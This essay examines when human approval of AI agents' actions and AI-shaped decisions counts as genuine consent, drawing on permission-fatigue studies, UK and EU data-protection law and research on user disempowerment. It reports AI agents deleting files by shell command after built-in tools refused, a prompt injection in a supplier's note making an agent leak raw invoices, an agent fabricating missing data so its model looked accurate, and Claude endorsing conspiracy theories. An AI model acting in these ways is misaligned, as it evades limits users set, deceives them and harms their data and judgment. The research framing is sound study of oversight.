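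Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of AI coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 80 reports, a contributing cause was that users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Among the reports that showed whether users could recover from the harm, 40 percent involved some permanent loss.

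People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful sessions, so these figures do not show how often agents cause damage. The model or the surrounding software also contributed to most of the cases. But the cases do show that a permission system can fail both when users stop reading the prompts and when they read them carefully.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' permission decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. How closely they checked also varied with trust and time pressure. The researchers conclude that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If the official approves fifty emails in a row, she may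 trust the agent with emails, or she may be too tired to check them.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. A refusal has a scope, just as consent does, and an agent that interprets every refusal as narrowly as possible will eventually find something the user didn't think to forbid. In reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, some agents that could not delete a file with their built-in tools deleted it with a shell command.

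The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic test described by the website Hyrax, in which 1,053 testers each faced a dangerous command and only 13.6 percent caught it. The share who caught it was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

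According to Hyrax, the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. The site takes this as a sign that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. This may be right, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. Either way, the rejections suggest that people will use a veto if the agent asks them about something they can judge.

### Rules written in advance

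An obvious remedy is to let people set rules once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

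One group approved or denied every action. The second group decided on only ten actions, because an AI model had reviewed them all beforehand and allowed the other eight. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Decided every action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
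|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, the share they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between rule-writing and automated review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

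Of their rules, 81 percent told the assistant to ask, which left the decision for later. People in this group approved on the spot 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided everything. Yan could not determine why. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. They reported feeling highly in control, as did the other participants.

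People can validly consent to more than they first asked for. The assistant asked 31 rule-writers about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them agreed. Many travellers would be glad of the call. But the rules did not match people's earlier stated preferences any better than automated review did, so it is hard to argue that the rule-writers were simply getting what they wanted.

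### Showing what a step would complete

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong step if the approval request describes only that step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw invoices.

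An interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and the earlier events that matter. It then shows their combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and leaves the user to judge whether that breaks the instruction.

The experiment had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe proposals, for a total of 960 decisions.

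- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact file, recipient and other settings.
- The chronological log added the original instruction and everything the agent had done, in order.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant ones.

| Interface | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Comprehension | Median time |
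|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points below the log's, but the 95 percent credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, which includes zero. The intervals for the 5-point gain in comprehension (−4.1 to 14.8) and the 1.7-point fall in legitimate approvals (−10.9 to 7.5) also include zero. The ledger was about 5 seconds faster than the log, and that interval only just excludes zero.

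The ledger did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with either interface, perhaps because one sentence cannot explain a long chain of steps. The experiment also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. A confidently worded false statement could be worse than a confusing log, and nobody has yet tested whether people would notice when a statement is wrong.

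### How much an approval tells us

If people approve legitimate and unsafe proposals equally often, their approval carries no information about safety. We can measure how informative approval is by dividing the approval rate for legitimate proposals by the rate for unsafe ones. Someone who approves everything or decides by coin toss scores 1.

The ratio is 91.7/55.0, or about 1.7, for the conventional prompt and 85.8/24.2, or about 3.6, for the ledger. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that a proposal was legitimate before review gives the odds that it is legitimate once approved. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, the odds before review are 9 to 1. Approval through the conventional prompt raises them to about 15 to 1, and approval through the ledger raises them to about 32 to 1.

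| Interface | Approval ratio | Share of approved proposals that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 1.7 | 6% |
| Detailed prompt | 2.1 | 5% |
| Chronological log | 2.7 | 4% |
| Ledger | 3.6 | 3% |

Out of 1,000 proposals, people using the ledger would refuse about 31 more unsafe ones than people using the conventional prompt, but also about 50 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe proposal would delete passenger records and refusing a legitimate one only makes the agent ask again, but not if both kinds of proposal only affect the font on a timetable.

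Small risks also add up over a series. If the official approves twenty actions and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 72 percent with the conventional prompt and 46 percent with the ledger. Even the ledger is therefore not enough protection for a long job with irreversible steps.

These figures are probably optimistic. Half the proposals in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. In ordinary use, people may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. If users approve 97 percent of ordinary prompts and 86 percent of dangerous ones, the ratio of the two approval rates is only about 1.1. If 10 percent of proposals were unsafe, about 9 percent of the approved ones would be unsafe too. The two rates come from different settings, so the ratio is imprecise, but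 it suggests that a tired user's approval is almost no evidence that an action is safe.

### Delegation or loss of consent

If the official's fortieth click means so little, she may give up little when something else replaces it. Whether she has delegated the decision or lost it depends on what replaces the click.

A standing rule is a form of broad consent. It is a valid delegation if she understands what it covers, can change it and hears about what the agent does under it. "Allow emails to drivers about timetables" could meet this standard, while "allow sending information" probably covers too much. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on what people repeatedly approve. Because Salerno and colleagues warn about fatigue, the software should first show her examples of what the rule would permit, including one she might dislike.

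Another way to reduce prompts is to make actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It prompts the user beforehand only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because reading can't be undone. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, YoloFS held the changes for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

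Holding an agent's actions for a final review preserves consent better than a standing rule does, because the user can see what the agent did and decide before anything becomes permanent. But this doesn't work for actions that take effect immediately, such as a phone call to a bus operator. The review could also become another long document that people approve without reading.

Automated review is the most contentious replacement for human approval. In Anthropic's test, its automated reviewer caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6 percent. Hossain and colleagues also tested software that blocked actions without asking anyone. Across two agents, it reduced the number of attacks that caused unsafe effects from 110 to 13 out of 240, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 to 206. If consent exists to protect people, these results strongly favour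 automated review. Medicine has a precedent in studies of anonymised health records, where the main risk is a data breach. Few patients can judge a database's security, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that technical and legal safeguards may protect them better than a consent form.

But a reviewer can know that a command is dangerous without knowing what the user wants. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. A reviewer with security expertise still wouldn't know whether the official would rather pay a penalty to the bus operator or keep the contract until spring. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software handle the clear cases and sending people the uncertain ones, with a statement of what evidence is missing. The same division would work for questions of value.

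It also matters whether the user chose the reviewer. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default on several of its plans, though users can change it. Users who read about the change and keep it have delegated approval to the reviewer, but those who never noticed it have not, even if it makes them safer. Similarly, defenders of opt-out organ donation sometimes say that people who don't object have given "presumed consent", which critics call a fiction. Opt-out donation may still be a good policy, but its defenders have to justify it by the lives it saves rather than by a decision nobody made.

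Broad consent in medicine also relies on reviewers who are independent of the researchers. Anthropic makes both the agent and its reviewer. It reports that business customers using automated review finish about 25 percent more code changes. This benefits customers, but it also gives the company a reason to prefer a reviewer that rarely interrupts. A city could ask an outside tester to plant dangerous requests and publish how many the reviewer misses.

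Finally, the record should show who approved what. If the official delegates forty steps to a software reviewer, the log should list forty approvals by the software, along with the rule she set for it and the date she set it. Listing the approvals under her name would credit her with forty judgments she never made and make a bad rule harder to discover.

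## Approving decisions about other people

A patient who consents to surgery is agreeing to something that will be done to their own body. But when a loan officer approves an AI system's recommendation to refuse a loan, the applicant goes without the money. A minister who signs an AI-written policy likewise binds people who never saw it. Even if such an approval is informed and voluntary, it doesn't show that the people affected have agreed.

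A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis is in an easier position, because her patient can still refuse the treatment she recommends. The loan applicant and the riders on the six bus routes cannot refuse the decisions made about them.

### Deciding for someone who cannot

Medicine's nearest equivalent is proxy consent, in which one person decides for a patient who lacks capacity. A proxy can follow either of two standards:

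- Under substituted judgment, the proxy chooses what the patient would have chosen if able to decide.
- Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what would be best for the patient.

Suppose an unconscious woman who has been a devout Jehovah's Witness for forty years needs a blood transfusion. Substituted judgment probably means refusing the blood, while a narrowly medical view of her best interests means giving it to her. English law uses the best-interests standard, but the Mental Capacity Act requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values, so the two standards overlap.

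Proxies have less freedom than patients. A patient with capacity may refuse an operation for a foolish reason, but her son, deciding on her behalf, has to justify his choice by her wishes or interests. The official is in the son's position, so she has to justify closing route 14 by the wishes or interests of the people affected.

The comparison with proxies has limits. A proxy decides because the patient can't, whereas most bus riders can say what they want. A proxy also has only one patient, while the official has thousands of riders, including a student who wants a late bus and a dialysis patient who wants an early one, and she can't use either standard to choose between them. The loan officer works for the bank, whose interests may conflict with the applicant's, so she isn't a proxy at all.

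### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. For years, many companies believed they could avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the final step.

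The case that upset this belief began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 percent. It outlined its method but would not reveal the factors it used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* (2024) that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan.

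In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision. A German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The European judges ruled that Article 22 applies to the score when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, they reasoned, a gap in the law would leave OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score's logic because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain logic it didn't know.

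The judges established that a bank employee's signature does not stop the score from being a decision. They did not rule that SCHUFA had acted illegally, and left the German court to determine whether German law validly authorised the scoring. They also did not say how carefully the employee must examine an application for the decision to be hers.

In the *Verfassungsblog* article, Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out a practical difficulty. The same score may count as a decision when one bank relies on it but not when another treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA has to know which rules apply before it processes the data, but it can't predict how every customer will use the score. Genicot suggests the law could treat all credit scores as decisions. He also points to an American law under which agencies must disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, regardless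 of how lenders use the scores.

The "almost all cases" finding is also limited evidence of how the employee decides. Suppose a loan officer refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. She may be copying the score, or she may have read every file and reached the same conclusion 95 times. The bank could find out more by removing the score from some files. If she then refused only 60 of 100 similar applicants, the score would be changing about 35 decisions in every 100. She might be right to rely on it, because it may contain information missing from the file, but the bank could no longer say that the score merely confirmed her judgment.

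### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains a parallel test for law enforcement, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the law enforcement test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. That test also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore make a click legally count as meaningful involvement even if the person clicking gave the decision no thought, much as the North Carolina statute could validate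 a consent form the patient did not understand.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) lists five things that the human should do or have:

- Review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome.
- Be able to influence the outcome.
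- Have the discretion and authority to change the decision.
- Have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- Take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The human should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before anyone applies. Human involvement is meaningful in one of the ICO's examples, where a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

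The guidance is not final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the ICO will withdraw the old guidance only once the new version is complete. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject under regulations from May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). It has been collecting evidence on AI agents for that code, with a deadline of 20 November, as Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports.

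### The candidates marked red

In hiring, an organisation can fail this test without noticing. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator dealt with thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates. The evidence suggested that the software was often making the decisions.

The ICO describes a manager whose software marks each applicant red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red candidates get an automated decision even though she clicked "reject" herself, while the green candidates get a human one.

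Spending five minutes on each of 400 red applications would take her more than 33 hours, and employers buy the software to save that time. British law does not require her to read them if her employer admits that the rejections are automated and provides safeguards. The employer must tell candidates about the decisions, let them put their case and contest the result, and have a human review it if they ask. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this later review "human intervention", to distinguish it from human involvement in the original decision.

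This choice follows from a change in the law's purpose. The old Article 22 banned most solely automated decisions with significant effects. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". A stricter ban still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

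The change gives employers a reason to exaggerate what their managers do, because they need not offer these safeguards if a human was meaningfully involved. A red candidate can then end up with neither a real review at the time nor a right to one afterwards. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1 percent of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and that many others call their systems "decision support". The ICO takes this to mean that many systems still have some human involvement, but its own findings on recruitment are a reason to doubt the "decision support" label.

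In a survey of organisations that use AI, 84 percent said they checked its outputs and 67 percent said they did so significantly. The employer that rejected the candidates marked red could honestly have given the same answer. A better check would be to record how long the manager spent on each red application and how many of her rejections she could explain without mentioning the colour.

### Automation bias and the AI Act

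Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can make people follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A loan officer might refuse a good applicant because of a low score, or fail to notice a forged payslip because the software raised no warning.

The EU's AI Act, whose ban on manipulation also protects decision-makers, addresses automation bias directly. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The requirements for these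 uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

Making people aware that an AI may sway their decisions helps only modestly. In the e-book experiment described earlier, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the number of people who took the chatbot's suggestions. A loan officer can likewise pass a course on automation bias and still trust the next score, especially if approval fatigue has set in. Having her write down her own view of an application before she sees the score would probably help more, because she would then have to notice any disagreement and decide what to do about it.

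### What the legal tests leave out

These rules cover much of the same ground as informed consent, but none of them covers all of it.

| Condition | SCHUFA | ICO draft | AI Act oversight duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Gives the applicant a right to information, but not the loan officer | Reviewer considers the relevant data, but need not see rejected options | Reviewer can learn the system's limits, but need not see rejected options |
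| Comprehension | Not tested | Training in how the system works, with no check that the reviewer understood this case | Reviewer must be able to interpret the output, with no check that she did |
| Capacity | Not tested | Training and qualifications, but no check for exhaustion or lost skill | Competence and training, with the same gap |
| Voluntariness | Asks how strongly the score affects the outcome, but not why | Authority to change the decision, but no mention of pressure to agree | Power to override and awareness of automation bias, but no mention of pressure to agree |

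The gap on pressure is surprising because the ICO had noticed the problem years earlier. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, and it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Evidence of genuine assessment matters because routine agreement alone might only mean that the system is good.

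The AI Act and the British draft also set different requirements for the reviewer. The Act's design rules mostly cover what she must be able to do, so someone who can override every score but never reads one could satisfy them. The ICO wants her to actually review each decision, which is closer to genuine approval.

The official's bus plan falls outside most of this law. Article 22 and its British replacement apply to decisions about particular people, and closing a route is not one. Route planning is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act either. The tests therefore give a rejected loan applicant more protection than they give thousands of riders whose bus route is closed.

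None of the tests covers what entitles the loan officer or the official to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that being entitled to decide is separate from deciding well. Suppose you are an excellent investor and your friend wastes his money. You would manage his finances better than he does, but that doesn't entitle you to manage them. Similarly, an accurate and fair AI system with a careful human reviewer may still exercise power that nobody had the right to give it.

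### Consent or public justification?

Consent is one possible source of that right. If everyone affected by an automated decision agreed to it beforehand, nobody could complain that someone else had imposed it. Stone and Mittelstadt think this rarely works for important decisions, for two reasons.

People often can't give informed consent because they don't know that a system is in use, or couldn't understand it if they did. They also often have no reasonable alternative. A defendant can't pick a court that doesn't use risk-assessment software. A family may find a school that doesn't use an algorithm for admissions, but it could be two hours away. Poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so their agreement is the least likely to be voluntary. Refusing is a real option only when little is at stake, as with a film recommendation. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best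 justify low-risk systems.

On one view, these decisions also need public justification. Those in power would have to defend them with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. The philosopher John Rawls called these public reasons and applied them to the basic structure of society. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a 2018 proposal by Reuben Binns to use them for algorithmic decisions too. The duty to give such reasons resembles the duty of a medical proxy. The official could defend closing a bus route with evidence that few people use it, but not by saying that she dislikes buses.

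Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reasons often aren't enough to reach a decision. For example, the designers of software that predicts which defendants will reoffend must decide how many people to jail unnecessarily to keep one dangerous person off the streets. Reasonable people disagree about that number, and appealing to equality or the rule of law won't settle it. The bus plan has the same problem, since "save money" and "protect access to hospital" are both good public reasons.

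Stone and Mittelstadt put more hope in democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Voters need not settle the technical details. Legislators forbid discrimination in insurance and decide who may sell it, for example, but they don't set anyone's premium. Critics reply that rich people have more influence than poor people in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this, but answer that an imperfect democratic process can still give a decision some legitimacy.

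This suits the bus case better than individual consent does, and it shows where authority might be missing. The elected council gave the official the power to close routes. But if the vendor set the system to minimise this year's spending, the vendor made a policy choice without the council's authority. The council could fix this by voting on the system's objective.

Democratic authorisation also gives the official a reason to read the briefing. The council delegated the decision to her, so its authority covers her judgment. If she signs whatever the system proposes, the riders are subject to a decision by something the council never appointed. Authorisation therefore makes her genuine approval more important, but can't supply that approval.

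### Asking everyone first

*AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025) takes the opposite approach and proposes that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them beforehand. The operator would publish a statement of the system's purpose, data, risks and benefits. The people affected would then decide whether to approve the system. They would be paid for the time this takes, and their approval would expire after a set period. Anyone affected by a system they hadn't approved, or in a way they hadn't approved, could file a complaint.

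In one example, a teacher wants to use a language model to write quizzes and grade essays. She explains the plan to the school's administrators and to parents, who decide on behalf of their children. If some parents object to the model's political values, the school can drop the model or add a second one with different values.

The proposal lets the people affected do more than hear someone else's reasons. It would also catch issues a reviewer might never think to ask about. For example, a parent whose child speaks a minority dialect has a strong motive to ask how the model grades that dialect.

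But if everyone must approve, one person can block a public policy. Suppose the bus plan affects 10,000 riders, each of whom independently has a 99.9 percent chance of approving it. The chance that all of them approve is about 1 in 22,000. A second model won't help, because the city can't both close route 14 and keep it open, whereas two pupils can use different software.

A patient's veto is acceptable because refusing surgery leaves other people's bodies alone, but a rider's veto affects other people. If one rider's veto saves route 14, the city may have to cut a library or raise taxes, and the people who lose out never approved that. Requiring unanimous approval would favour people who prefer things as they are.

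Hodel and Kotut concede that their ideal is "practically infeasible", and offer it as a way to rethink regulation. They also suggest measuring the share of affected people who approve of a system. If a city required 80 percent approval, consent would become a vote, and the dialysis patients might be in the other 20 percent. Those patients would need some protection that a majority couldn't remove, such as a guaranteed way to reach the hospital.

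Other parts of the proposal would work without a veto. The city could publish the system's objective and the rejected plans a month before the official signs, pay a few riders from each route to examine them, and give her their objections in their own words. It could also let riders complain if the closures differed from the published plan. The official would still decide, but she would know what the dialysis patients thought before making her decision.

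## Criteria for genuine approval, applied to one case

An official who has heard from dialysis patients may still sign a plan without thinking about it. The city needs checkable criteria to tell whether she has thought about it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a trade-off that affects any such criteria. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while testing how people actually oversee AI systems takes a lot of resources.

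### Singh's three kinds of validity

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, proposes criteria for valid consent that AI agents could use. Consent seems to require both a state of mind and a message that expresses it. A patient who silently decides to have an operation has not yet permitted anyone to operate, and a patient who signs the wrong form has sent the message without meaning it.

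Singh's solution borrows from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people can question any statement in three ways. They can ask whether it is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether it is justified in its context. Applied to consent, this gives three kinds of validity:

- Objective validity requires that the person consents freely, through an act that others can observe.
- Subjective validity requires that the person is mentally able to consent, means to do so, pays full attention, and has true beliefs that include the relevant facts.
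- Practical validity requires that the rules allow the consent, and that whoever receives it has neither dominated nor misled the person.

Suppose an official clicks "approve" while arguing with someone on the phone. Her click is free and observable, and nobody misled her, but it lacks subjective validity because she was not paying attention. Attention is not a separate condition among the four for medical consent, but it matters more for someone who approves hundreds of plans a year than for a patient who has one operation.

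In a later summary of the paper, Singh moves true beliefs from subjective to objective validity. This changes little, since valid consent needs them either way. Many of the criteria are hard to check, which is a bigger problem. Singh acknowledges that software can't detect some of them with a sensor or simply ask the user about them, and would need a long dialogue instead. Singh also writes in the summary that the person must not be under the other party's "power or influence", which would rule out ordinary persuasion too.

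### Why a contented yes proves little

A user's honest answer can still mislead. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, propose an ethical framework for chatbots that seem human and caring. They point out that someone under coercion may state her decision firmly, and that someone who has gradually handed her judgment to a chatbot may be entirely satisfied. Neither firmness nor satisfaction is therefore evidence that a decision is the user's own.

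Xu and colleagues describe two ways a chatbot can take over a decision. It can influence the user without her noticing, for instance by warmly presenting one option as the caring one. It can also replace her judgment over months of use, as she stops forming her own reasons and stops consulting people who might disagree. They would therefore examine how she reached the decision, asking whether she had real alternatives, whether the reasons were hers, and whether she could have disagreed.

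These are better questions than whether she is happy with the result. But the framework's rule "never treat agreement as authorization" goes too far if taken literally, because people authorize things by agreeing to them. A more workable rule would be that agreement alone is not enough. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that current systems can't reliably do what their framework prescribes.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

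Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what happens when people hand their judgment to an AI assistant. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that:

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- the person's value judgments do not reflect their own values;
- the person's actions do not fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above wildlife. Or her beliefs and values might be unaffected, but she might submit an AI-written comment that misstates her position because she is short of time.

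This definition concerns how things turn out for the person, whereas the conditions for consent mostly concern how she came to agree. Relying on AI is not disempowering by itself. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she can still go where she wants.

Transcripts rarely show people's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls prescriptions and shapes what the patient knows about their own health, but this harms the patient only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their interests.

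They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's own account of the study.

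| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that distortion actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was much more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development. Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

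Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most expressed no regret. People asked Claude what to do and accepted the answer, usually without Claude pushing them towards a decision.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had actually made distorted value judgments or taken distorted actions. But it remained above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

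These ratings could affect how companies train assistants. Developers often use a preference model to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering ones much.

The study's main limitation is that it measured the potential for distortion rather than outcomes. A man who asks Claude to write a break-up message may mean every word of it. But the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The researchers saw only conversations with Claude, and saw each one in isolation. Users who leave ratings may be unusual, and we don't know how they would have rated a different answer. The potential for distortion became more common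 in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only reflect a change in who left ratings.

Even so, the ratings are a good reason not to judge approvals by how satisfied the approver is. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a similar problem in a small study of professional work. They gave 20 professionals half an hour with an AI agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, a fact stated in the instructions. By default, the agent made up the missing records from the same figures it then used to make predictions. The resulting model looked at least 90 percent accurate, but this number was meaningless.

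Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this error. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. People's stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how involved they stayed. An organisation would therefore learn more by watching how people approve plans than by asking them about it.

### Seven criteria

AI-shaped decisions need three criteria besides the four medical conditions. The first, independent advice, comes from the law of undue influence, where it is the main part of the *Etridge* safeguards. The second is scope, or what the approval permits, and the third is withdrawal, or the approver's power to end it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, supports the last two criteria. It argues that users should be able to authorize one task without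 authorizing another, and that revoking permission should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any pending actions.

Regulators have already suggested some ways to test human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends limiting reviewers' workloads, periodically testing their decisions without the system's help, and letting them stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why.

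The table combines these ideas into one list. The combination is a synthesis, and the last column shows which tests have a source.

| Criterion | Observable test | How an approval can pass in form only | Origin of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An outsider compares the briefing with every option the system generated and finds nothing important missing | The missing options are in a file that nobody opens | Synthesis |
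| Comprehension | The approver works out how the plan would affect someone the briefing does not mention | The approver repeats the briefing's summary | Synthesis |
| Capacity | The approver finds the flaws in a practice plan, in the usual time and without the system | The approver has the right job title | Adapted from EDPS |
| Voluntariness | The approver records a view before seeing the recommendation, and rejecting takes no more effort than approving | There is a "reject" button, but anyone who presses it has to write a report | Synthesis |
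| Independent advice | An adviser with no stake in the plan, and with other sources of information, reports before the decision | The adviser reads only the system's briefing | Adapted from undue influence law |
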